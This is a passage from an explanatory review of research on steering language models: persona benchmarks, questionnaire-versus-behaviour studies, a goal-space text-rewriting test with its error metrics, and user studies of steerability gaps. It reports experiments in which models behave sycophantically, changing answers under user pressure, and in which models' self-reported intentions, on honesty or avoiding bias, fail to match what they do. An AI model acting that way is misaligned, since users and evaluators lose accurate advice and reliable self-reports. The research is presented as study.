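| Model | No steering | Off-topic examples | Subreddit's name | On-topic examples | Name and on-topic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
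| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 36.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.9 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 48.7 | 52.0 | 57.5 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.7 | 57.3 | 59.1 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3 | 53.6 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.5 | 58.5 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.6 | 26.1 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 31.1 |

Within a family, larger models generally did better. When models were given both the name and on-topic examples, Llama scored 36.6 percent at 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 64.6 percent at 70 billion. Qwen levelled off, scoring 64.5 percent at 32 billion and 64.1 percent at 72 billion. DeepSeek-V3 scored little better than guessing, although it is far larger than any of the Llama or Qwen models. Chen and colleagues suggest the reason is that its training data were mostly not in English, but a fault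 in how the test read its answers could produce the same scores.

More examples did not help much. Going from 12 to 36 examples raised Llama-3.3-70B's score only from 64.3 to 64.5 percent. Miehling and colleagues saw a similar leveling off. Fine-tuning on the examples usually worked worse than putting them in the prompt.

Some of the finer comparisons are unreliable. Chen and colleagues report that Mistral-7B averaged 64.2 percent with on-topic examples, a large gain, but its highest score in any of the 19 domains with the same kind of prompt is 63.0 percent, so the average must be wrong. The 53-point gap they highlight between two models on abortion is based on only 32 items.

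The paper's abstract gives human accuracy as 81 percent, about 16 points above the best model. The only similar figure in the body is a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which measures agreement after removing the share expected by chance. The four human volunteers chose between two options, while the models chose among four. If the two options were equally common, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and a kappa of 0.815 would mean raw agreement of about 91 percent. Correcting the best model's 64.6 percent for four-way guessing gives (64.6 − 25) / 75, or about 0.53. People probably did better than the best model, but the 16-point gap compares results from two different tasks.

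The unsteered scores are also surprisingly high. Without steering, a model sees the same question whichever community the tester has in mind. If the two communities always gave different answers, the model could match only one of them on each question and would average at most 50 percent. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 54.9 percent, so the communities must share an answer on roughly a tenth of the questions, and probably more. A model can match both communities on those questions without being steered. A stricter score would count only the cases in which a model gives each community its own distinct answer.

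### Echoing the prompt

A model might do well on these tests by matching words. For example, Miehling and colleagues pair the steering statement "It's important to do a thorough job in your work" with a test statement that describes a "haphazard approach to tasks rather than being thorough and careful". They use different statements for steering and testing, which prevents exact copying, but a model can still answer no based on the shared word "thorough".

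In STEER-BENCH, GPT-4o wrote the on-topic examples and the test questions together from the same comments, so an example can come close to revealing an answer. On-topic examples raised Llama-3.3-70B by 9.4 points over its unsteered score, while off-topic examples, which come from the same community but concern other subjects, raised it by 3.3 points. Much of the gain from on-topic examples therefore seems to come from information about the particular topic rather than a general grasp of the community's outlook. Repeating material from the examples cannot explain all of the improvement from steering, because the subreddit's name alone added 5.8 points.

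*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports a more direct test using questionnaire items rewritten to make it less obvious what each one measured. The models' answers to items about the same value became less consistent. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, strengthened the expected pattern on the original items but not on the rewritten ones. A model's personality may therefore appear coherent partly because the model recognizes the questionnaire.

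How the questions are asked also affects the results. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire with an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other features. The wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected a model's position on the axes. Requiring a model to reason in free text before choosing an answer also changed its position.

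Their design averages over different orders of the options, so a model that guesses at random or always picks the first option scores at the centre. A small model may therefore look moderate when it is hardly responding to the statements. The yes/no test has the same problem. A model that says yes to everything scores 50 percent on every dimension, because a yes counts towards the dimension on half of the statements and against it on the other half.

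Larger models separated the political personas more clearly, but the authoritarian-left persona failed to move most models in the authoritarian direction. Most of the models started on the libertarian side and had plenty of room to move, so a ceiling effect cannot explain this. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) suggests a general reason for such resistance, which is that extensive training as helpful and harmless assistants pulls models back from other roles, such as a six-year-old child or a struggling student.

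### When a caricature scores well

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes caricature in simulations of social groups as exaggerating stereotypes at the expense of realistic variation within a group. The tests described so far do little to penalize it. Noever and Hyams asked for extreme traits, and the steerability index is highest when every answer points the same way. A model playing an extravert therefore scores higher if it claims to love every party than if it sometimes prefers to stay at home, as most extraverts do. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study caricature.

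STEER-BENCH has one correct answer to each question for each community. Suppose 70 percent of a subreddit's members would choose B and 30 percent C. A model that always answers B gets full marks, while one that reproduces the split gets 70 percent. The benchmark measures whether a model can identify a community's typical view, which is useful, but a researcher who wants to simulate the community's members also needs the model to reproduce the minority's answers.

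Comparisons with real survey answers show that this narrowing happens in practice. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compares human responses with those GPT-4.1 gave when assigned full personas. In one large dataset, the model's answers varied less than people's on 94.7 percent of outcomes, and the median spread was 63 percent of the human spread.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) is more optimistic, reporting that the distribution of personality scores moves closer to human norms as profiles become more detailed and realistic. It attributes many known problems, including bias and a lack of diversity, mainly to insufficient detail. The two findings may be compatible, because a simulated population can have roughly the right distribution of scores even if the model is wrong about particular people. The optimistic result concerns questionnaire answers, so it does not show that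 the simulated people would behave realistically.

### Answers compared with behaviour

Noever and Hyams also had GPT-3.5 play historical figures in conversation, and their abstract describes the model as "precisely replicating their philosophies". The transcript of Gandhi talking to Nelson Mandela falls short of that description. The two mostly thank each other for their kind words, then confuse their identities. Gandhi eventually writes "I am not Mahatma Gandhi" and signs the message "[Your Name]". The same model could probably have filled in a questionnaire as Gandhi without making this kind of mistake.

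Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, made a systematic comparison using 12 models. To test for sycophancy, they gave the models an agreeable persona and had each one answer a moral dilemma twice, the second time with a user's opposing opinion, to see whether it changed its answer. They also gave the models a self-controlled persona and tested risk-taking with a card game in which turning over more cards can bring larger gains or losses.

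The personas strongly affected the questionnaire scores. The researchers measured the effect by trying to predict from a model's scores whether it had the persona. In one version of the test, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 52. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03, and by at most about 1.4 with other wordings of the persona. Risk-taking did not reliably predict the self-controlled persona.

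One objection is that agreeable people do not always give in to others, so perhaps the behaviour should not have changed much. Even in humans, broad traits predict specific actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked more specific questions. They asked a model about its intentions in the card game it was about to play, rather than whether it was cautious in general. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about their own confidence, and implicit bias.

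When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific answers predicted models' behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, with an average correlation of 0.40 on every task except implicit bias. There, models that expressed stronger intentions to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses. The Big Five answers barely predicted behaviour, even in the same conversation.

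The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' answers about sycophancy stayed fairly consistent between the two setups, but their sycophantic behaviour did not. The questionnaire had probably acted as a prompt, so a model that had just discussed giving in to others then behaved in line with what it had said. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama-3.3-70B kept a clear positive link overall between what they reported and what they did.

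Kocielnik and colleagues gave each model 30 character descriptions. These personas made its questionnaire answers steadier from one conversation to another in three-quarters of the cases, but no model's behaviour came to match its answers. For honesty, the correlation between answers and behaviour was lower with personas than without them. The same-conversation result does suggest that text about a specific behaviour can influence that behaviour, so telling a model directly to resist pressure from users may work better than giving it a stubborn character.

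Advice is closer to what people ask of chatbots. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire statements into more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas and had 25 models answer in their own words, without personas. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. In one dilemma, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland was about to end, and the user had not yet checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking, while all ten human annotators preferred to wait.

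This contrast may exaggerate the inconsistency, since the midpoint of a rating scale is not equivalent to an even split between two actions. Comparing models gives stronger evidence, because those that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. The advice also varied little on dilemmas that divided people evenly, where a model's repeated answers agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time on average.

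Debevc and colleagues also tested their political personas on two practical tasks, detecting hate speech and classifying the sentiment of texts on various topics. In hate-speech detection, the personas had modest effects compared with the size of the model and the group targeted. In sentiment classification, models agreed most with the reference labels when they had a centrist persona or none. The effects varied by task and dataset, and a model's position on the political questionnaire did not reliably predict them.

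## Rewriting tests: how close the output lands to a set target

A rewriting test measures the text a model produces, rather than the answers it gives about itself in a questionnaire. The tester supplies a passage, asks for changes such as "harder to read and a little longer", and computes how much each attribute of the text changed.

Chang and colleagues presented the final version of their rewriting test at the AAAI conference in 2026. They wanted to fix two weaknesses in other benchmarks. First, benchmarks built from real conversations mostly contain common requests. People often want a text to be more formal and longer, for example, but rarely more formal and shorter. Second, a single score cannot show whether the model also changed something it wasn't asked to change. *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, an earlier workshop paper by the same team (Chang, Wiens and colleagues,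 2024), had already attributed poor steerability to such side effects.

### Four attributes on one scale

The test treats every text as a point in goal-space, whose axes are measurable attributes. It uses four attributes that a fixed formula can compute, so that an error in the score would reflect the model rather than a fallible judge.

| Attribute | Measure | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
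| Reading difficulty | Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Heylighen-Dewaele score, based on parts of speech | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | MTLD, based on how soon words repeat | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

The Flesch-Kincaid grade depends only on the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

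A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a grade of 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about 9.9.

The formality score is based on the observation that informal language depends more on context. It adds up the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, subtracts the percentages of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, adds 100 and divides by two. If the first group makes up 60 percent of a text and the second 30 percent, the score is 65.

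To compute MTLD, a program reads through the text and tracks the ratio of distinct words to all words. Each time the ratio drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, the program starts a new chunk. The score is the average length of the chunks, so repetitive text scores low.

The endpoints in the table come from 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, book passages and recaps of television episodes. For each attribute, the researchers scaled the middle 95 percent of values to run from 0 to 1, and counted anything lower as 0 and anything higher as 1. A rewrite at grade 20 therefore scores the same as one at grade 13, which can hide a large overshoot.

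### Choosing the targets

Texts in the collection are unevenly spread over goal-space, so the researchers gave rarer kinds more weight when sampling. They drew 64 source texts and set 32 targets for each, making 2,048 requests in all. Each target changes three randomly chosen attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and leaves the fourth unchanged. The researchers wanted every request to be feasible, so an attribute that starts at 0.8 can rise by at most 0.2.

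A template turns each target into words. It adds "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier for changes in between. By default, the prompt also includes an instruction not to change anything else, even if the result sounds unnatural.

A model could score well by writing an unrelated text with the right attributes. To check for this, another language model compared each rewrite with its source, and a person reviewed the ones it flagged. Nearly all of the rewrites passed.

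### Three measures of a miss

Let s be the starting point, t the target and o the output. The steering error is the straight-line distance between target and output:

steering error = ‖t − o‖

Its average over all the requests is the model's steerability score, so lower is better. The error has two parts, which we can find by drawing a line from s to t. One part runs along the line and shows whether the model moved too far or not far enough. The other runs at right angles to the line and shows how far the model strayed from it. If u is an arrow of length 1 pointing from s to t, the two parts give two further measures:

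miscalibration = |(t − o) · u| / ‖t − s‖

orthogonality = ‖(t − o) − ((t − o) · u) u‖ / ‖o − s‖

Miscalibration divides the first part by the distance the user requested. Orthogonality divides the second part by the distance the text moved, so it is the share of the movement that was perpendicular to the requested direction. All three measures are zero for a perfect rewrite.

Suppose a text starts at 0.3 on both reading difficulty and formality, and the user asks for a difficulty of 0.6 with no change in formality. In the original units, the user wants to go from grade 5.8 to grade 8.9. The model's output scores 0.5 on both, which puts it at grade 7.9 and makes it noticeably more formal than the starting text.

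- The output is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.2 too high on formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.224.
- The user asked for a move of 0.3 and the model fell 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33.
- The text moved 0.2 on each axis, a total distance of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283, of which 0.2 was sideways. Orthogonality is 0.2 / 0.283 = 0.71.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested direction and the actual one. A score of 0.71 corresponds to 45 degrees, so the model moved equally far on both axes. The score does not mean that 71 percent of the change was unwanted.

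Orthogonality also rises when a model changes the requested attributes in the wrong proportion, which is not a side effect in the ordinary sense. Suppose a user asks for an increase of 0.3 in difficulty and 0.6 in formality, and the model delivers 0.6 and 0.3. Its orthogonality is 0.6, although it changed nothing that the user wanted to keep. This matters for the main test because every request there involves three of the four attributes.

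### Results for models up to 2025

The researchers tested models from the GPT, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, along with OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 0.429. Picking a random level for every attribute gave 0.770, but that baseline is easy to beat. From the sampling rules, we estimate that a model returning every text unchanged would have an error of about two-thirds of a unit before any rounding. By that rough standard, Llama-3.3-70B moved texts only about a third of the way to the target.

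Larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.455 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.353 for Llama-3.3-70B. Orthogonality improved much less, from 0.816 for Llama-3-8B to 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B. The score of 0.718 was the best of any model on a single attempt and corresponds to a typical deviation of about 46 degrees. The other model families followed the same pattern.

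Both components could improve while the overall error hardly changed because they have different denominators. Miscalibration is divided by the distance requested, and orthogonality by the total distance moved. Suppose the requested move is 0.3. Model A moves the text 0.1 in the requested direction and 0.1 sideways, meaning in attributes the user didn't ask to change. Model B moves it 0.25 in the requested direction and 0.22 sideways. Model B has lower miscalibration (0.17 against 0.67) and lower orthogonality (0.66 against 0.71), but both have an error of about 0.22. Model B gets closer on the requested attribute but changes the others about twice as much.

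### Requests that go against the current

To see where the side effects come from, Chang and colleagues looked at requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality. They plotted how Llama-3.3-70B's rewrites changed both attributes, using arrows to show the direction of change. The arrows formed what they call a "current" from easy, informal text toward difficult, formal text. When the prompt asked only for harder text, the rewrite usually became more formal too.

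Under the formulas, a text can become more difficult without becoming more formal. Replacing words with longer synonyms raises the Flesch-Kincaid grade and leaves the mix of nouns, verbs and pronouns unchanged. But difficult texts are often formal, and the model appears to treat the two attributes as linked.

The effect is clearest in requests for the unusual combination. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.404 on requests to move both attributes in the same direction, and 0.535 on requests to move them in opposite directions, such as "harder to read but less formal". GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and the larger DeepSeek model also did worse on the opposed requests.

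The researchers checked whether the source texts could explain the link. They took a large set of Llama-3.1-8B's rewrites and removed the changes they could predict from the source text and the instructions. In the remaining changes, many of the correlations between attributes had the opposite sign from those in the source texts, so the model was not simply reproducing the source texts' patterns. The check does not show whether the model learned its habits from its training data, which are far larger than the 64 texts.

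The researchers also repeated the main test without giving extra weight to unusual source texts, and the results were nearly the same. This comparison varied the texts but not how they drew the requested changes, so it doesn't show whether rare requests are harder than common ones. The gap between 0.404 and 0.535 is direct evidence that rare requests can be harder.

### Better prompts and repeated attempts

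The easiest remedy is to reword the request. Using Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tried adding specific suggestions such as "Reduce the use of contractions", asking the model to propose edits before making them, and specifying levels on a scale from 1 to 10. The suggestions improved calibration, and combining them with removal of the instruction not to change anything else lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality stayed high under every wording.

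The instruction not to change anything else reduced side effects a little, but models that received it also made less progress on the attributes they were supposed to change, so there seems to be a trade-off.

Another remedy, best-of-N sampling, takes more compute. The model writes N versions, and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's on one attempt, and its orthogonality fell to 0.673. Some failures in the main test therefore occur even though the model can produce a better output, a problem that user studies examine as the steerability gap.

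Making more attempts reduces the error slowly. Each doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts, five doublings from 4, could not have brought it below about 0.25. The method also requires a program that is given the exact target and can score every attempt. A user who just wants a friendlier letter has no such program and would have to read the versions to choose one.

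### Training on the steering error

If good rewrites exist but are rare, training might make them common. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality. Each request asked the model to change one of them. The model wrote 64 rewrites per training request, and a program computed their steering errors and kept the eight best and eight worst. Training then made rewrites like the best ones more likely. A main training run took about six days on one graphics processor, or a day and a half on four.

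The evaluation used 1,024 requests about texts the model had not seen in training. The table gives averages, whereas the main test used medians.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Original model, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
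| Trained on full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training the model on the full error reduced that error by 60 percent, and a single attempt by the trained model beat the best of 128 attempts by the original model. Nearly all of the gain came from calibration. The paper's text gives the trained model's orthogonality as 0.121, but its table lists that figure for best-of-128 sampling and 0.160 for the trained model, which is slightly worse than before training.

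The original model's average of 0.147 understates the side effects of its rewrites, however, because it returned the source text unchanged for 135 of the 1,024 requests. If each of those copies counts as zero, the average for the remaining requests is about 0.169. The trained model never copied the source, so its average of 0.160 suggests that side effects stayed about the same when the models did rewrite the text.

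The original model's average of 0.147 is also far below the medians above 0.7 in the main test. An average and a median are not directly comparable, and the copying lowers the average. But changing one attribute out of two is also much simpler than changing three out of four, because the model doesn't have to keep several changes in proportion. The high orthogonality in the main test therefore probably reflects the difficulty of coordinating several changes as well as true side effects.

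### Why fixing one error can worsen the other

The two middle rows of training results show the effect of rewarding only one of the two measures. In the earlier example, with a start at (0.3, 0.3) and a target at (0.6, 0.3), an output at (0.6, 0.9) has the requested difficulty, so its miscalibration is zero, even though its formality has risen by 0.6. A reward based only on miscalibration does not penalize that rise. Since formality tends to rise with difficulty, the easiest way to hit the difficulty target has side effects, and orthogonality rose to 0.366 under this reward.

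An output at (1.0, 0.3) moved in exactly the right direction, so its orthogonality is zero, but it went more than twice as far as it should have. An output at (0.1, 0.3) also has an orthogonality of zero, even though the text became easier to read when the user wanted it harder. A model trained only on orthogonality can therefore overshoot or even go backward without penalty. The model trained this way had an average miscalibration of 1.463, while a model that returned the text unchanged would have scored 1.

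Chang and colleagues conjecture a similar explanation. Each partial reward is flat over large regions of goal-space, so many very different rewrites earn the same reward and training does not push the model toward any one of them. The full steering error, by contrast, is zero only at the target.

### What the trained model does differently

The researchers trained the model on requests to change one attribute, but also tested it on requests to change both. Orthogonality, where lower is better, averaged 0.216 before training when the two changes went in the same direction and 0.330 when they went in opposite directions. After training, the averages were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap closed mostly because scores on the easier, same-direction requests worsened by 0.106, while scores on the opposite-direction requests improved by only 0.013. The researchers nevertheless present the gap's disappearance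 as a sign that the model controls the attributes more independently.

Two examples in Chang and colleagues' appendix show how training changed the rewrites. In the first, the task was to write a "much more informal" version of a news story about a talent-show judge. The original model copied the story. The trained model's version begins "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now". Its formality score fell from 56.7 to 39.4, as requested. However, the added filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which raised the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 9.9 to 12.6. That rise is 0.267 on the 0-to-1 scale, which equals the remaining steering error.

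The second prompt is a request to make a Reddit post about a farewell party more formal and easier to read. The original model's version began "The aforementioned incident transpired last night" and raised the reading grade from 6.0 to 13.2. The trained model wrote "The events of last night occurred after midnight." It still used longer words than the source, but shorter sentences offset them, and the grade came out at 5.8. This is an improvement but falls well short of the request, because a prompt without "slightly" or "much" called for a drop of at least two grades. The researchers also picked the request on which side effects had shrunk the most, so the example is a favourable one.

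The paper's training experiments used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and two attributes. The paper suggests that larger models might gain more, and that a goal-space with more dimensions could bring new difficulties.

### Whether the scores match what users mean

Another objection to the formulas is that their scores may not match what people mean by "readable" or "formal". By the Flesch-Kincaid grade, the gossipy version of the news story is harder to read than the original because its sentences run on, but some readers would disagree. Similarly, a user who asks for a more formal letter may want courtesy and the right form of address, which the formality score doesn't count.

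Chang and colleagues reply that their attributes are "illustrative, not normative" and that others can substitute better measures without changing the definitions. They also had Llama-3.1-8B compare rewrites with their sources without using the formulas. It agreed with the formulas 73 percent of the time on which version was more formal, 73 percent on reading difficulty, 67 percent on lexical diversity and 84 percent on length. These figures are above chance but not high. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the model's errors, since it differed from the formulas on length in 16 percent of cases, and a program can measure length by counting words. Human readers would have been a better check, but the paper reports no human comparisons.

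Vague wording also affects the scores, since nobody can infer from "slightly" that the target is 0.15 rather than 0.12. The researchers therefore sort both the requested and the achieved changes into the ranges that the wording implies, with boundaries at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 in each direction. They don't penalize a model for landing on a different point within the right range. They accept that some miscalibration will remain, because a model may treat "much" as a different amount than they do.

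This solution works only if the ranges match ordinary usage. For reading difficulty, "slightly" means one or two school grades, which seems reasonable. For length, a linear scale from 78 to 1,509 words makes "slightly longer" an increase of roughly 140 to 290 words. That suits a long article but would more than double a 100-word post. A model that added 20 words would follow the instruction as most people understand it but still miss the target. When a request covers three attributes, such a mismatch also disturbs their proportions, which increases orthogonality. The current from difficulty to formality is better evidence of side effects because it appears even when the prompt doesn't mention formality.

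Some targets may also be impossible to reach. The researchers keep each attribute within its range, but there may be no text that has the requested combination of attributes and keeps the original content. Best-of-N sampling found outputs closer to the targets than the first attempts, so at least some of the error was avoidable. It does not show how close a perfect writer could get, so an error of 0.45 may include some error that no model could remove.

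### Measuring and correcting over several rounds

The test gives the model only one turn, whereas a person who finds a draft too formal can ask for a revision. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that their measures would also work for longer exchanges.

In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) show how much repeated correction can achieve on one attribute, reading difficulty. They defined five levels of difficulty as ranges on the average of four readability formulas. In the first part of the study, three models each wrote passages from a prompt that specified the topic, level and length. Only 21 to 32 percent of the passages landed in the requested range. Passages were too extreme at both ends of the scale, about two to three grades too easy at the two easiest levels and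 about nine to twelve grades too hard at the two hardest. A scale that stops at grade 12.9 would miss most of the error at the two hardest levels.

In the second part, a program measured an existing passage and had the model replace words or restructure sentences. It accepted an edit only if the passage moved closer to the target range and kept enough of its names, numbers and keywords. Each passage went through at most five rounds of editing, with an average below two, and 92.5 to 98.8 percent of the passages reached the range.

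| Model | One prompt | Measured and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 92.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 21.1% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | not tested | 95.0% |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the models wrote new passages in one part and edited existing ones in the other. The harness also kept editing until the passage satisfied the formula used to judge success. As Zhou and colleagues emphasize, the result therefore does not show that people would find the passages easier or harder.

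The larger gap for steerability is that nobody measured formality or lexical diversity. The harness fixes miscalibration on one attribute, and it could be causing side effects like those seen when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on miscalibration alone. Its content check would also accept a passage that changed "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent". But the harness could include more checks, and a natural next experiment would be to have it reject any edit that raises formality.

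### Evidence from newer models

The newest models in the main study date from 2025 and include GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and the Qwen3 family. The team's public code, MLD3's *Measuring the steerability of large language models*, lists a few other families the researchers have tried, such as Gemma 3 and Phi-4, but none from 2026. Nobody appears to have published results of this test for a 2026 model, so the error figures don't describe the best current systems, which may do considerably better.

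Newer models still seem to change attributes that users did not mention. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. All three models moved each feature in the same direction. The rewrites had longer words, a more varied vocabulary and fewer first-person pronouns. The study measured lexical diversity with MTLD, as Chang and colleagues did.

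The same shifts occurred when the prompt was just "Please rewrite the following story," not only when it asked the models to "improve" the story, a request that might reasonably include such changes. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32 percent smaller on average but didn't reverse them. That instruction was better at stopping the models from adding flourishes than at making them keep contractions and first-person pronouns.

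Rewriting can change a text much less than this. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how language models and people edit essays. The models cut the share of pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, whereas people revising their own essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. Losing pronouns makes a text more formal on the Heylighen-Dewaele scale. These two studies set no numerical targets, so we cannot calculate a steering error for the 2026 models from them, but they describe a drift in the same direction as in the older models.

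## User studies: whether people can reach an output the model can produce

Chang and colleagues used a template to write requests. In a user study, a person writes them, which is closer to ordinary use but makes a failure harder to interpret. If someone asks for a poster and gets a poor one, the model may be unable to make a better one, or it may be able to but the person couldn't find the words that would produce it.

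### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

Vafa and colleagues separate these two possibilities. Let r(x) be the value of an output x to one user with one purpose. X is the set of all possible outputs, and S is the producible set, which contains every output the model is able to generate. Write r*(X) for the value of the best output in X, r*(S) for the value of the best output in S, and h for the output that the user ends up with. Then:

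r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)]

The left side is the user's total shortfall from the ideal. On the right, the producibility gap comes first, followed by the steerability gap.

Suppose the ideal poster scores 1, the best one the model can produce scores 0.9, and the one the user gets scores 0.5. The producibility gap is 0.1 and the steerability gap is 0.4. A model that could draw anything would close only the producibility gap, since the steerability gap depends on how easily people can direct the model.

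A model can have a small steerability gap and still not be useful. If a model can make only one poster, worth 0.3, its steerability gap is zero but its producibility gap is 0.7. The user is worse off than with the first model, whose total shortfall was 0.5.

Vafa and colleagues produced a milder version of this trade-off with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, an image generator. It builds each picture from random noise determined by a number called the seed, which normally has about 4.3 billion possible values. When they restricted the model to one, two or three seeds, people came closer to the pictures they were aiming for, but the model matched pictures from other generators less closely. The trade-off is not inevitable, since DALL-E 3 is more capable than DALL-E 2 and people did not find it harder to steer.

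### Asking people to copy an output

Researchers usually can't calculate either gap, because they don't know the user's goal and the producible set is too large to search. Vafa and colleagues solve both problems by asking people to use a model to reproduce an output it has already generated, so the researchers know the goal and know that it is in the producible set.

In this setup, other people judge how far an output is from the goal, and the output's value is the negative of that distance. The goal has a value of zero, so the steerability gap is the distance between the goal and the person's copy.

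The method tests each model on pictures that model produced, so people using a model that draws simple pictures have simple pictures to copy. This makes the method less suited to ranking models than to showing a gap between what a model can produce and what people can get it to produce.

### Ten image models

The larger of the two studies used ten image models. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Vafa and colleagues report making 554 goal images from captions in a public collection. Each of 277 people tried to copy two of these images, with five prompts for each, and saw every result before writing the next prompt. They made 2,770 attempts in total.

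Separate raters imagined wanting the goal image and getting the copy instead. They found 60 percent of the copies unsatisfactory, and would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27 percent and "very satisfied" with 10 percent. This standard is strict, since someone who needs a picture of a vineyard for a slide would accept many pictures that don't closely match a particular one. But the task was also easier than normal use, because the people describing the goal image could look at it as they wrote.

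Raters judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first in 62 percent of cases, against 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers conclude that refining a prompt does not reliably help. That is fair for any one user, but people did improve on average. On DreamSim, an automatic measure of how similar two pictures look, the average score for eight of the models rose from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth. The standard errors were 0.008 and 0.007, so the improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance.

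Poor descriptions explain only part of the problem. The raters also decided whether each prompt better described the goal or the image generated from it. If a model follows its prompts closely, a prompt should fit the resulting image at least as well as it fits the goal. But raters chose the goal for 54 percent of first prompts and 62 percent of fifth prompts. People's descriptions of the goal seem to have improved more than the images did.

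Randomness also contributes to the gap. The same prompt gives a different picture with a different seed, and people did not know which seed had produced the goal image. When a follow-up let people choose their own seeds, the average score hardly changed (0.674, compared with 0.672). But chance could still have a large effect, because nobody is likely to guess the right seed among billions. A better check would be to run the goal's original caption again with new seeds, which would show how much of the gap would remain even with ideal wording.

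### Rewriting a prompt without seeing the goal

People's best attempts scored 23 percent higher on DreamSim than their first ones. Some of this gain would occur even if they learned nothing. If five attempts had random, unrelated scores, the first would have a one-in-five chance of being the best, so the best would beat it 80 percent of the time, while the last would beat it half the time.

Vafa and colleagues therefore needed a baseline for repeated tries. They took 100 of the goal images and gave GPT-4o the first prompt that a person had written for each. They asked it for more detailed rewrites of the prompt without showing it the goal or any of the person's results. They made an image from each rewrite and kept the score of the one closest to the goal. GPT-4o achieved 52 percent of the human improvement with as many rewrites as the people had, and 87 percent with 20.

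The baseline shows that a best-of-five score greatly overstates how much people learn from feedback. This doesn't mean that half of their progress was luck, because GPT-4o was instructed to add detail, which may help by itself. People and GPT-4o may also have made the same gains in different ways, people through understanding and GPT-4o through variety.

Blind rewriting also works only if someone who knows the goal picks the best image. Without that choice, it can make results worse. In *As generative models improve people adapt their prompts*, nearly 1,900 participants tried to match target images using DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which a language model automatically revised their prompts. DALL-E 3 brought people closer to the targets than DALL-E 2 did, but automatic revision removed about 58 percent of that advantage. A rewriter that does not know the user's goal may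 add unwanted details.

### Five language models and a list of forbidden words

Text is harder to test this way because a person can paste in the goal and tell the model to repeat it. This makes almost any short text both producible and easy to reach. To prevent such copying, Vafa and colleagues barred people from using words from the goal unless those words were also in the starting text.

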